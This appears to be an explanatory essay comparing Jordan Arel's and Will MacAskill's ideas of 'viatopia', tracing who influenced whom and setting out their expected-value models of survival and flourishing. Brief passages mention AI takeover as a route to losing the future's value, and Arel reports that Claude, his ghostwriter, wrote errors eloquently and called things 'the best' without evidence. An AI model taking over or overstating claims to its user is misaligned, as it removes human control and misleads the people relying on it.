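# Jordan Arel's viatopia and Will MacAskill's "Better Futures": shared ideas, influence and differences

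## What do MacAskill and Arel mean by viatopia?

Viatopia is a term from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is one of the top moral priorities. It means an intermediate state of society that is not ideal but from which people have a good chance of reaching a future close to the best one available. The philosopher Will MacAskill introduced the term. Jordan Arel, an independent researcher, adopted it in 2025 for an idea he says he had been developing under other names. Both want society to be in a good position to choose its long-term future before it commits to one, but they develop the concept differently.

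MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. According to Forethought's profile page *William MacAskill*, he was an associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford and wrote *Doing Good Better* and *What We Owe The Future*. He is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, which he cofounded with Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. Forethought launched publicly in March 2025 to study how society might get through a rapid transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. It took its name from an older body, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, and has some legal and administrative continuity with it, but the team and research programme are new.

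Arel publishes mainly on the Effective Altruism Forum. His author page there, *Jordan Arel*, lists posts going back to April 2022, including a 2024 series on designing "artificial wisdom" and, from October 2025, four linked essays about viatopia.

### MacAskill's two definitions

MacAskill describes viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future" in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026). Forethought also published the essay on its site as *Viatopia* (2026). The name means "by way of this place", and MacAskill thinks of viatopia as a waystation.

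A footnote makes the idea more exact. A society is a viatopia if its expected value comes to at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Write V* for the value of a best feasible outcome, and the condition on a society S is:

E[V | S] ≥ 0.5 × V*

The left-hand side is an average over all the ways society's future might go, weighted by their epistemic probabilities, meaning the degrees of belief that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would hold. If we rank every way things could go from today, from worst to best, V* is the value at the 99.99th percentile, which leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of anything better. This ties V* to what could realistically happen, since a better future with less than that chance would not raise it.

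MacAskill also uses "outcome" in a special sense, to mean the whole history of a society, including how it reached its final state. People who think good ends cannot redeem a bad process can therefore use the definition too. They may deny that a history is near-best if a dictator seizes power and then imposes a benevolent plan, even if its later centuries are very pleasant.

The formal version includes a wide range of societies. Suppose a best feasible outcome is worth 100 and a valueless future 0. A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 54 and qualifies. A society with an even chance of 100 or extinction also qualifies, if extinction counts as 0. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation he cofounded, MacAskill described a near-best future as one at least 90% as good as the best we could have. A society certain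 to end up at 50 has no chance of such a future, so few people would call it "on track" for one, yet it qualifies too.

MacAskill offers an alternative definition for people who doubt that value comes in measurable amounts. Under it, a viatopia has a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The coin-flip society and the society stuck at 50 both fail to meet this definition, which seems closer to the informal wording than the main definition does.

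MacAskill had defined viatopia slightly differently in *Better Futures*, his essay series of August 2025, as a state in which society "can guide itself towards near-best outcomes". Arel quotes this phrase in *Why Viatopia is Important* (2025). A society could meet that definition without ever guiding itself towards those outcomes. By January 2026, MacAskill was defining viatopia by where a society will probably go.

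### Utopianism, protopianism and what a society needs

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two older ways of thinking about social progress. One is utopianism, by which he means working out an ideal end-state and then aiming for it. He thinks its record is bad, even leaving aside the atrocities people have committed for utopian ideals. From Plato's *Republic* onwards, writers have confidently described perfect societies that later readers found dystopian. He sees no reason to expect our descendants to think better of our own designs.

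Protopianism is the futurist Kevin Kelly's name for the opposite policy, which Karl Popper had earlier called piecemeal engineering. Protopians solve the most urgent problems one by one, without a large picture of where society should go. MacAskill compares this to a hill-climbing algorithm, which always steps upward and so never crosses a valley to reach a higher hill. He likes much about protopianism, but he objects that the transition to superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and protopians have no principled way to rank them. For example, they have no principled way to decide whether governments should speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

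A forum commenter named Simon asked MacAskill for examples of how the three outlooks lead to different actions, since protopians want most of what viatopians want. Rob Wiblin, interviewing MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, went further and suggested that the notion might be vacuous. MacAskill conceded that it is "deliberately a framework concept", then gave examples. A utopian might build an AI that follows classical utilitarianism, or another theory they favour, and hand the world over to it. A protopian might rush ahead because death and poverty are plain evils that AI could end. Someone aiming for viatopia would accept a delay in those benefits if rushing risked locking in a bad future.

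Wiblin objected that an AI that might soon kill everyone is also a near-term problem. MacAskill answered that such a risk is harder to evaluate, and that protopianism gives no grounds for calling one problem much more important than another. This is only partly convincing, since a practical problem-solver can surely rank extinction above disease without a theory of where history should lead. The two approaches differ more clearly in their advice on decisions that hurt nobody for decades but rule out better futures. Such decisions don't look urgent, so a protopian could easily overlook them.

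To say what a viatopia might contain, MacAskill borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, who described "primary goods" as things rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. "Societal primary goods" are the equivalent for a whole society: things worth having whatever future its members are aiming for. His list runs:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
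- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other contests that leave everyone worse off
- the ability to reap gains from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

MacAskill adds a provisional list of conditions that would help a society to steer. The society should keep many futures possible, and its people should be able to reflect on their values and want to do so. Its deliberations should favour better arguments over time, and its decision procedures should help people to get what they value. The arrangement should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

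Within a day, David Mathers pointed out on the forum that the essay didn't mention concentrated power or wealth, which a society should presumably avoid if it wants to end up somewhere good. MacAskill seems to agree. In a later interview, he listed how widely power is distributed first among the questions any account of viatopia must answer, and described himself as "very pro distribution of power".

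### Why the long reflection is only one candidate

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier promoted the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity, safe from calamity, would debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be. In *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, Arel (2025) puts its length at anywhere from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one proposal for what viatopia could be, partly because superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection might finish quickly, and he considers it unwise to build a long duration into the concept.

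Other candidates involve no collective period of reflection. MacAskill mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own ideals, members may leave, and no community may impose its vision on another. MacAskill's own "morally exploratory world", from *What We Owe The Future*, relies on people's free choices to let the best societies win out over time.

Simon proposed markets, with taxes on harmful side effects and rules against monopoly. Ord replied that Simon had overstated what the theorems of welfare economics show. Competitive markets reach a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and a world with one person in luxury and eight billion in misery can meet that condition. Simon accepted that the proposal had to include redistribution. The exchange is a small example of how people can use the concept of viatopia, with one person proposing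 an arrangement and others asking where it would lead.

A reader of the essay's edition in Forethought's newsletter suggested that perhaps a society should aim for viatopia "all the way down" and never give a final answer to how to live. MacAskill's definition allows this, provided that a future in which society stays open-minded forever could itself be near-best.

### Arel's stages of reflection

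Unlike MacAskill, who starts from a society, Arel starts from a process. In June 2025 he used "Optimal Reflection" to mean the process with the highest expected value for evaluating all crucial considerations and forming a strategy for humanity's future. "Crucial consideration" is Nick Bostrom's term, which Arel applies to any factor that could materially change how valuable the future is. "Optimal" refers to a balance of the process's feasibility, the quality of the strategy it would produce, and whether anyone could act on that strategy.

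The long reflection was one candidate. Another was Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI works out and does what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Arel also named Owen Cotton-Barratt's "good reflective governance", meaning institutions that keep re-examining their own aims and results.

Arel divided Optimal Reflection into four sub-processes:

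- *Meta-reflection* is research on how to design the rest.
- *Seed reflection* is a process, or a state of humanity, that reliably develops into deep reflection.
- *Deep reflection* directly researches all crucial considerations and produces a strategy. In June it was the end stage only.
- *Ongoing reflection* deals with considerations as they arise.

Arel presented viatopia as the global form of seed reflection. He described a condition of humanity that is extremely good in itself and also highly likely to develop into Optimal Reflection, and he believed this was what MacAskill called viatopia. The requirement that it be extremely good in itself is Arel's addition. Under MacAskill's formula, a society's present happiness counts only as a tiny part of its whole history, so a fairly grim society with excellent prospects could qualify. Arel had a political reason for adding the requirement,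 because he thought people would accept a reflective society more readily if they enjoyed living in it.

Arel had posted the June essay as a draft for reviewers, saying that he did not yet endorse its conclusions, and his terminology later changed. By October, in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025) was using "Deep Reflection", previously his name for the last stage, to mean the comprehensive examination of crucial considerations in general. In January 2026, in a comment under MacAskill's essay, he described deep reflection as a state in which society has reflected comprehensively on how to achieve a high-value future and is likely to act on what it has learned. He placed this state just before humanity realises its potential and said that it is "not quite the same as viatopia".

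MacAskill defines viatopia by its prospects, while Arel defines it by its place in a sequence, so a society could meet one definition but not the other. Suppose one faction has permanently claimed every other star system. Everyone else could still examine all the crucial considerations and make the best of what was left. Their society could perhaps still count as seed reflection, since Arel speaks of the best *achievable* future. But MacAskill measures a society against how good the future could be as judged from today, so theirs would fall short if most of the value lay in those star systems.

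A society might also have excellent prospects even if most of its members never reflected deeply. This case matters more than the reverse because MacAskill thinks it is the hopeful one. He told 80,000 Hours that the most promising route to a near-best future is compromise, in which a minority with the right values trades with everyone else. He would call a society that compromised in this way a viatopia, but it would meet Arel's June 2025 definition only if deep reflection lay ahead of it.

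Arel's January comment narrows this gap by calling deep reflection the kind of thing "we should hope viatopia is ultimately moving us toward". If deep reflection is a hope and no longer part of the definition, Arel can accept MacAskill's concept in full and add a substantive claim about what good prospects require.

### Is a waystation easier to describe than a destination?

Mathers's other comment on MacAskill's essay raises a more fundamental objection. Mathers asks why, even if people are bad at describing utopia, we should expect them to be any better at describing viatopia. If they are just as bad or worse, planning for viatopia is useless or actively harmful.

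The essay offers a partial answer through two examples. A teenager with no idea of a career can still know that a good education keeps options open, and adventurers lost in the wilderness can know that they should climb to higher ground and look around. Both examples are appealing, but they rest on experience. Many teenagers have gone to school before, and people have long climbed hills to find their way, but no society has passed through a transition to superintelligence. Some political waystations have also failed to lead where they were supposed to. Soviet doctrine, for example, described the dictatorship of the proletariat as a passing stage on the way to a classless society.

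The idea of societal primary goods gives MacAskill better support, because we can check that something serves many different ends without knowing which end is right. Extinction would defeat nearly every aim that anyone has, so the case for keeping catastrophic risk very low holds despite almost any mistake about ultimate value. Mistakes also do less harm at a waystation than at a final destination, as long as the waystation actually keeps other futures open.

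The steering conditions are shakier. Wei Dai, another commenter, observed that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and doubted that most people have the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He thought a solution might need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning should work. If it does, nobody can design deliberations in which better arguments win without first settling something about as hard as the nature of the good. MacAskill also acknowledges that many people who worry about existential risk would rather concentrate power than spread it, and says theirs is "not an insane view". Mathers would predict this kind of disagreement among well-informed people about one of the waystation's most basic features.

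The formal definition doesn't help here, because applying it means estimating the value of whole histories, and MacAskill starts from the premise that people today cannot do that well. They have to rely on the list of goods and conditions instead. Mathers's objection therefore seems weak against the goods and fairly strong against many of the conditions.

Arel's version is easier to observe, since one can at least see whether a society is studying the questions that matter and whether its leaders heed the results. But it relies more heavily on the assumption that comprehensive reflection leads somewhere good, and Wei Dai's doubts apply directly to that assumption. Arel would lower the stakes by starting with meta-reflection, so that nobody has to design the final process now. Someone would still have to design the seed, though, and Mathers could ask the same question about that design.

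## How did Arel come to use the word, and who influenced whom?

Arel took the word "viatopia" from MacAskill and has credited him with it since at least June 2025. He says he had reached the idea behind it on his own, in an unpublished book draft. There is clear public evidence that MacAskill influenced Arel and none so far that Arel influenced MacAskill. Arel's claim of independence is harder to judge because it depends mostly on documents he hasn't released.

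### From a book draft to a borrowed word

Arel writes on his forum author page that he decided at about 13 to prioritise existential risk and the long-term future. He later drafted a book he called "Ways to Save The World" or "Paths to Utopia". He dates the draft to 2021, before he discovered effective altruism in January 2022 and moved to Berkeley to do longtermist research.

By July 2024 Arel was drawing on MacAskill's work in public. Nathan Young, a forum user, had asked in *If there were another discussion week* (2024) what the community should debate next. On 10 July Arel suggested trajectory change, meaning raising the value of the long-term future in ways other than preventing extinction. He wrote that people like MacAskill had argued it might matter as much as existential risk. He later said he had based the suggestion on MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe The Future*.

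The forum held a debate on almost exactly this question in March 2025. Arel had made his suggestion in a two-sentence comment eight months earlier, and has said he doesn't know whether it made any difference. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*, didn't mention Arel and gave other reasons for the topic. He wrote that forum users had moved away from the label "longtermism" and so risked ignoring projects that neither common-sense morality nor extinction prevention would recommend.

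Arel started his research on reflection for this debate and posted the resulting essay about three months late. Tremlett's suggested reading may have shaped it, since the list included material on the long reflection and a post on "good reflective governance", and both became leading examples in the essay. Arel may have known them already.

Forethought launched in the same month as the debate. It listed mapping out what a desirable "viatopia" would look like as one of its research avenues, and explained the word as a state of the world that is very likely to lead to a very good future. The word was therefore public more than three months before Arel used it in his essay on 29 June 2025. He identified the global form of seed reflection with "what I believe William MacAskill calls 'Viatopia'", and said it was also the subject of "Paths To Utopia". He didn't say where he had come across the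 word. His "I believe" suggests that he was matching his own idea to a term he had seen explained only briefly, but this is a guess.

*Better Futures* followed on 4 August. MacAskill (2025) announced the series on the forum in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, where he wrote of "what I've been calling viatopia". He said that getting closer to viatopia was the key priority in the world today, but that the series didn't discuss the concept further. In October, Arel gave the concept a much bigger role, calling it the unifying framework without which the series would be a list of isolated interventions.

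### The October essays and their ghostwriter

Arel wrote his four viatopia essays in three days, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an AI model made by Anthropic, as his ghostwriter. They were for a competition on the theme of the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. He posted them on 21 October 2025 and reposted corrected versions on 31 October. Arel says the large majority of the ideas are his and that Claude often expressed them well, but he missed some obvious errors in the first versions and some subtle ones that embarrassed him. He warns that Claude can be eloquent and "completely wrong", and that it tends to call things "the best" or "the most important" without good evidence. He makes a partial exception for the essay on buy-in, which he excerpted from a longer piece he had written.

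Several of the corrections change who gets credit for what:

- The first version presented Arel's diversity mechanism as the core of MacAskill's "bootstrapping to viatopia". The corrected version treats them as separate proposals.
- The first version credited Anthony Aguirre, who argues for "keeping the future human", with wanting human values to evolve slowly. In the correction, Aguirre's main concern is whether people can control AI, and the point about values is Arel's.
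- In the first version, MacAskill had emphasised the importance of viatopia "in conversations". The correction keeps the claim about emphasis but drops those two words.

The last change is easy to miss, but someone who relied on the first version could report that the two men had discussed viatopia in person, which Arel's corrected text doesn't say. The 31 October versions are therefore the ones to use for his views. Even in those, some nuances of wording may be Claude's, and Arel apologises for any subtle errors that remain.

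### What Arel learned from MacAskill

Arel reports one direct exchange, in which he asked MacAskill for feedback on his own work and MacAskill shared the *Better Futures* series with him. Arel doesn't date this, so he may have seen the series before or after its publication. He also doesn't say whether MacAskill read or commented on the work.

He calls pursuing "the good de dicto" a major takeaway from the series. This means wanting whatever turns out to be good. Philosophers contrast it with wanting the good "de re", which means wanting a particular thing that one believes to be good. Suppose Ana and Ben both plan to cover distant planets with rainforest. Ana wants to do whatever is best and currently thinks that's rainforest, while Ben simply wants rainforest. They act the same way until they learn that most of the animals living there would suffer badly. Ana then drops the plan, but Ben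 carries on.

This addresses a weak point in Arel's scheme. A society could reflect for centuries, reach the right answer and then ignore it, if the people in charge were like Ben. In June, Arel had written about getting decision-makers to agree to a process of reflection, which is a separate problem from whether they would care about its results. The corrected October essay also gives MacAskill more credit here than the first version. Claude's draft had Arel saying he had not "adequately emphasized" the idea in earlier work, while the correction says he had not articulated it at all.

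Arel also credits MacAskill and Forethought with changing his attitude to power. He says he initially stressed realpolitik and the importance of influencing whichever party gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. He now gives more weight to cooperation and mutual gain, though he still thinks strategic advantage matters in some scenarios.

The earlier position is hard to find in Arel's June essay, where he already proposed a compromise under which everyone on Earth could have almost any utopia they chose. He also treated a powerful group locking in its own values as a threat. The shift may have begun before *Better Futures* came out, perhaps through MacAskill's older work or through drafts. Or Arel may have expressed the realpolitik only in private writing. Either way, the only account of the change is his own. He still has reservations about cooperation.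 In the title of an August 2026 post, he worries that some international agreements "may lead to permanent dictatorships".

A more recent post by Arel may also borrow from MacAskill. In 2025 MacAskill suggested that effective altruists could contribute to "a second Enlightenment" by working out the social, cultural and institutional framework for "the Age of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). On 11 September 2026 Arel published *Questions for the "New Enlightenment" in the Age of AGI*. Both men use the phrase "the Age of AGI", and Arel's quotation marks suggest that he took "New Enlightenment" from someone. MacAskill is the obvious candidate, but he wrote "second", not "new", and the title doesn't name him. Arel may well have been echoing MacAskill, but the title alone can't establish that he was answering MacAskill's call.

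### Did Arel influence MacAskill?

In announcing *Better Futures*, MacAskill thanks his co-authors Fin Moorhouse and Phil Trammell, five other members of the Forethought team, and "a huge number of commentators" whom he doesn't name. Arel could be one of the commentators, but MacAskill doesn't say so there, and he doesn't mention Arel in his replies to readers under the announcement.

In the notes to the January 2026 essay, MacAskill lists ideas that resemble his own. He names Toby Ord for the long reflection, Robert Nozick for meta-utopia, and the blogger Scott Alexander for "Archipelago", a similar scheme of separate communities. He also praises Eric Drexler's "Paretopia", the idea that AI could create such abundance that everyone would get far more of what they want by working together. Arel has a similar idea, which he calls existential compromise and lists among the points where he and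 MacAskill converge. But he says a proposal by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman inspired it. Both men therefore point to other people as sources for the idea, and neither says that MacAskill got it from Arel.

Moorhouse later answered readers' questions in the forum's *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. His answers cover space governance, power concentration and whether AIs can reason morally, and Arel's name doesn't come up.

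Arel describes one exchange in which MacAskill may have considered his argument. Arel says that Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, criticised his framework of crucial considerations in a since-retracted comment on MacAskill's series, and that MacAskill replied. If Shulman was criticising Arel's framework, MacAskill presumably knew of it by then. By Arel's account, though, MacAskill suggested in his reply that only a small number of factors might affect the value of the future, whereas Arel thinks there may be more than a hundred.

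The next public contact came on 7 January 2026, when Arel commented on MacAskill's viatopia essay less than two hours after MacAskill posted it on the forum. Arel wrote that he was "quite literally shocked at the convergence of our research". He said he had drafted a piece the night before on "primary and secondary cruxes" that seemed closely related to MacAskill's societal primary goods, and he offered to share time-stamped copies of this work if MacAskill was as incredulous as he was. No reply from MacAskill appears under the comment, but this means little, since he didn't reply to any of the other commenters there either, including Ord.

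Arel had more success with the forum's organisers. Tremlett asked for suggestions in *Propose a debate topic* (2026), and on 24 January Arel proposed a claim of his own, that if humanity avoids existential catastrophe, most future value depends on whether it carries out "a comprehensive reflection process". In 2024 he had asked the forum to debate one of MacAskill's claims. Tremlett included Arel's proposal in a shortlist of ten in *Vote on our next debate week* (2026). It got 18 points, tying with one other proposal for third place, while a statement about democratic backsliding led with 58. Forum readers were evidently willing to take the claim seriously, but the vote doesn't show whether MacAskill was.

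The dates make it unlikely that Arel had a large influence on *Better Futures*. MacAskill described it as "something like eight years in the making", which puts its beginnings around 2017. Arel's draft dates from 2021, and he didn't publish it. He could still have had some influence despite the missing acknowledgements, since people absorb ideas from drafts and comments without remembering the source.

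### Did Arel reach the idea independently?

In October 2025 Arel wrote that he and MacAskill had both "independently developed viatopia-like concepts". This claim is only about the concept, as Arel has never said that he coined the word. MacAskill almost certainly did develop his version independently of Arel, for the reasons just given. Whether Arel developed his independently of MacAskill is in doubt.

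Arel's strongest evidence would be the 2021 draft, because he wrote it before he found effective altruism. He has described it publicly in fairly general terms, as imagining "broad innovative strategies for preventing existential risk and improving the long-term future", which could fit many books. The title "Paths to Utopia" suggests an interest in the route, but someone with a fixed utopia in mind, an approach MacAskill rejects, would also need a route. To support the claim, the draft would have to describe an intermediate state of society that is valuable mainly for where it could lead, and leave the destination open. In June 2025 Arel said the book was about a state very much like this, but the word was already public by then, and authors easily find their current ideas in their old drafts.

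His other evidence is "seed reflection", a term he used in 2025 and regards as his equivalent of viatopia. It doesn't show much independence from MacAskill's older work. The June essay's first example of a reflective process is MacAskill and Ord's long reflection. In his acknowledgements, Arel says the essay "could not exist in its current form" without earlier work by MacAskill, Bostrom, Ord and others. He has also told Ord that Ord's work on moral uncertainty helped him appreciate how important a comprehensive reflection process is. In the same comment, he said he had discovered longtermism and other moral ideas on his own.

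On the other hand, Arel can't have copied the details of seed reflection from Forethought's launch announcement, which explained viatopia in only one line. The division of reflection into stages and the political case for making viatopia pleasant to live in both seem to be his own work. Two people who had read the same authors on the long-term future could easily arrive at similar intermediate goals independently.

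Arel offered his time-stamped notes as evidence about the cruxes piece, which he published on 14 January, a week after MacAskill's essay. The notes could show that he wrote the piece before he read the essay, but they would not show that he reached the idea independently of MacAskill. His public writing already gives some support for the earlier date, since in October he wrote of finding "a few good proxies for progress toward better futures", a looser form of the same idea. But by then he had also quoted MacAskill's August description of viatopia as a society with very low existential risk, many flourishing moral viewpoints, many open futures and thoughtful decision-making. That description is a short list of desirable intermediate conditions, and anyone who started from it might well arrive at something like societal primary goods.

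Arel plausibly had an early form of the idea in 2021, and nothing in the record contradicts him. Only the draft itself could show how close that early form came to viatopia.

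## Why do both think survival is not enough?

MacAskill and Arel both think that humanity could survive this century and still lose most of what the future could be worth. Each multiplies the chance of survival by the value we can expect if we do survive, and both suspect that too few people are working to increase that value. But Arel thinks many more things have to go right for that value to be high, which makes him more vulnerable to an objection from Carl Shulman.

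### Survival multiplied by value

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls the two quantities Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving, or S, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or through a takeover by AI that creates almost nothing worthwhile. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if we avoid that, on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. Futures in which we fail to survive add roughly nothing, so:

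EV ≈ S × F

In MacAskill's example, the chance of survival (S) is 80% and the expected value of the future if we survive (F) is 10% of a best feasible future. He says these figures are close to his own view. The overall expected value is then 8%. Removing all near-term risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would also add 2 points.

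Nobody can completely solve either problem, so the figure of 36 measures room for improvement and is little guide to what a year of work would achieve. For small changes, an extra percentage point of F is worth 8 times an extra point of S. These ratios also depend heavily on the starting values of S and F. In a supplement to the series, MacAskill and Philip Trammell give ratios of scale from 1.9 (S at 65%, F at 50%) to 9,801 (S at 99%, F at 1%). For someone who puts survival at 10% and flourishing at 80%, survival has 36 times the scale of flourishing.

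MacAskill and Trammell add that preventing a catastrophe tends to save worlds with less valuable futures. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is still 10% and the risk is still 20%. But if we learn that our work averted a catastrophe, the chance that we live in the badly run world rises to 95%, and the expected value of the future we saved falls from 10% to 1.9%.

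They also guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, because people already want to live. They estimate that Americans would collectively pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country, while few people worry about subtle moral errors thousands of years from now. This lack of concern also counts against working on flourishing, because it is easier to act on a fear people already have than to give them a new one. MacAskill regards tractability as the weakest part of his case, and claims only that flourishing is comparable in priority to survival.

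### How a wonderful future could fall far short

The argument depends on F being low, and 10% may seem too gloomy for a future without catastrophe. *No Easy Eutopia*, which Moorhouse wrote with MacAskill for the series, tries to explain why F could be that low. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all very happy and free, on an Earth with its nature restored and hardly any animal suffering.

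In their forum summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and finm (Moorhouse's username) (2025) compare this utopia with a gamble that has a one-in-ten chance of the best possible future and otherwise ends in extinction within a few centuries. Their intuition strongly favours the utopia, which implies that it is worth more than 10% of the best case. They conclude that this intuition is mistaken, because such a society could still have a serious flaw that its members never notice.

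Population ethics, the study of how to value populations of different sizes, gives one example. If value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, a small population of very happy people has almost none of the value that a vast one could have. On other theories, creating the vast population could be a mistake. A society might also treat digital minds as property when they deserve rights, or fill space with blissful machines when knowledge and friendship matter too. According to the essay, most of these questions have no safe option that would turn out well on every reasonable moral view.

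Moorhouse and MacAskill model this by multiplying factors. Suppose a future gets six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021 because one score is very low. If there are N independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected product is 2^−N. With five factors, that is about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. The average future therefore achieves about 6.5% of the value of the 99.9th-percentile future, which is not far from MacAskill's 10%.

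This is explicitly a toy model. Nobody has measured the factors or shown that they are independent. Since no factor can fall below zero, the model also leaves out futures worse than extinction.

The essay also makes a second argument that doesn't depend on the model. It divides moral views into "easygoing" ones, on which many different futures are close to the best, and "fussy" ones, on which few are. Total utilitarianism is fussy because it requires people to use almost all accessible galaxies for whatever produces the most wellbeing. A view with an upper limit on value can also be fussy. If it limits goods and bads separately, then on a natural way of modelling it, using even one part in 10²² of all resources for bad ends can rule out a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to construct easygoing views without other implausible results.

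A small target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly. So F is low only if few future people try to find out what is best, or if those who do lack influence.

### Arel's comparison

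In his June 2025 essay, Arel compared work on Optimal Reflection with work on AI safety, which he used to represent all efforts to prevent extinction. In one break-even case, a little more of either would do equal good if survival is 44% likely, successful reflection is 33% likely, and success makes the future ten times as valuable. He assumed that both are equally tractable and that reflection doesn't significantly increase extinction risk.

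Arel published a summary without the underlying formula, but his numbers fit a simple one. The following is a reconstruction. Let E be the chance of avoiding extinction and R the chance that reflection succeeds if we do. If a surviving future is worth 1 without successful reflection and 10 with it, then:

EV = E × [(1 − R) × 1 + R × 10] = E(1 + 9R)

A small increase in E adds value at a rate of 1 + 9R, which is 3.97 when R is 0.33. A small increase in R adds value at a rate of 9E, which is 3.96 when E is 0.44. The two rates are nearly equal, as they should be at a break-even point.

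Another of Arel's results supports the reconstruction. He says that if successful reflection made the future infinitely better, rather than ten times better, work on it would be only 4/3 as valuable as work on survival. If we replace 10 with any gain G, the ratio of the two rates is (G − 1)E / (1 + (G − 1)R). As G grows, this approaches E/R, which is 0.44/0.33, or 4/3. The ratio stays small because we must survive to reflect, so a bigger gain from reflection also makes survival more valuable.

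Dividing the formula by 10 puts it on MacAskill's scale, where Arel's E is MacAskill's S and (1 + 9R)/10 is MacAskill's F. Both models multiply survival by flourishing, but Arel's also assumes that flourishing depends entirely on whether reflection succeeds. At Arel's break-even point, F is about 40%. MacAskill's 10% for F would correspond to R = 0, or no chance of successful reflection. With survival at 80%, an extra percentage point of R would then be worth 7.2 times an extra percentage point of survival. The shared form is poor evidence that either man influenced the other, since anyone who gives extinction a value of zero and calculates an expected value will get a similar product.

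Arel estimated that reflection work was plausibly five times as valuable as AI safety work at the current margin, mainly because it was more neglected. He estimated very roughly that 1,200 people worked on AI safety and 100 or fewer on reflection, and he expected a small field to have easy early wins, such as founding the first organisation devoted to it. He also thought reflection might be just as urgent, because a powerful group of people could use moderately capable AI to lock in their values before any AI was able to take over.

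The ratio of 12 to 1 is at the low end of MacAskill and Trammell's range. But a field can be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, and Arel admitted that reflection still lacked concrete proposals like those AI safety can offer policymakers. He did not endorse the draft's conclusions, so he was putting forward the "five times" figure for criticism.

### Factors and considerations

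By October, Arel was writing about dozens to over a hundred crucial considerations that multiply in expectation, some of which could change the value of the future by a factor of two, ten or more. He distinguished these from MacAskill's factors, which are properties of the future itself, such as how well it treats digital minds. Arel's considerations include such properties, but also what we must know and do to reach a good future. For example, whether an AI treaty would hold is a consideration in Arel's sense but not a factor in MacAskill's.

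The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since *No Easy Eutopia* also lists mistakes about decision theory and about how to reflect. Still, Arel's wider definition makes multiplication harder to justify. A strategic mistake usually lowers the value of the future by making one of its properties worse. If ten considerations all affect whether a dictator takes power, multiplying ten separate penalties for getting them wrong would count the same loss repeatedly.

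The number of considerations matters a great deal if they really are independent. Suppose each carries a 10% chance of an error that halves the value of the future. Each then multiplies expected value by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and n of them multiply it by 0.95^n. These probabilities are invented for illustration, and the table assumes that survival is certain.

| Considerations | Expected value, compared with no errors | Gain from making one consideration safe |
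|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 4.1 points |
| 13 | 51% | 2.7 points |
| 14 | 49% | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.03 points |

MacAskill's main definition of viatopia requires an expected value of at least half that of a best feasible future. A society could face at most 13 such considerations and still qualify, or nine if survival were only 80% likely. With 100 considerations, a future with no errors is so unlikely that even the best feasible one, at the 99.99th percentile, would contain an error. Expected value would still be only 1.2% of that future's value.

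### Shulman's objection and the replies

Shulman made his objection on 10 August 2025, under the forum summary of *No Easy Eutopia*. He argued that if value depends on many factors multiplied together, we will still get many of them wrong after any improvement we make. Raising the future from 10^−10 to 10^−9 of the optimum is a tenfold gain, but it is tiny compared with what can be gained in a world where better reasoning, bargaining and wealth lead society to get things right. He would therefore rather protect such worlds from disasters such as a permanent dictatorship.

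The table shows the same effect. Making one consideration safe raises expected value by about 5% in every row, but the absolute gain is about 130 times as large with 5 considerations as with 100. Someone who thought both cases equally likely should act almost entirely as if there were 5 considerations.

Carl Shulman's comment was neither retracted nor written about Arel's framework, though Arel describes it as both. According to the forum page *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, Shulman removed only a duplicate, and the original is still posted. It addresses MacAskill's series and doesn't mention Arel, so MacAskill's reply isn't evidence that he had considered Arel's work. The objection does apply to Arel's framework, however, and more strongly than it applies to MacAskill's series.

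MacAskill replied the next day that it depends on the number of factors: "If 100, then yes. If 5, then maybe not." He suggested that the best opportunities might lie where value is multiplicative but the factors are few. Arel summarised him as suggesting that there may be only a few factors, but MacAskill was talking about where work would have the most impact. MacAskill also conceded Shulman's point for roughly the number of considerations Arel has in mind.

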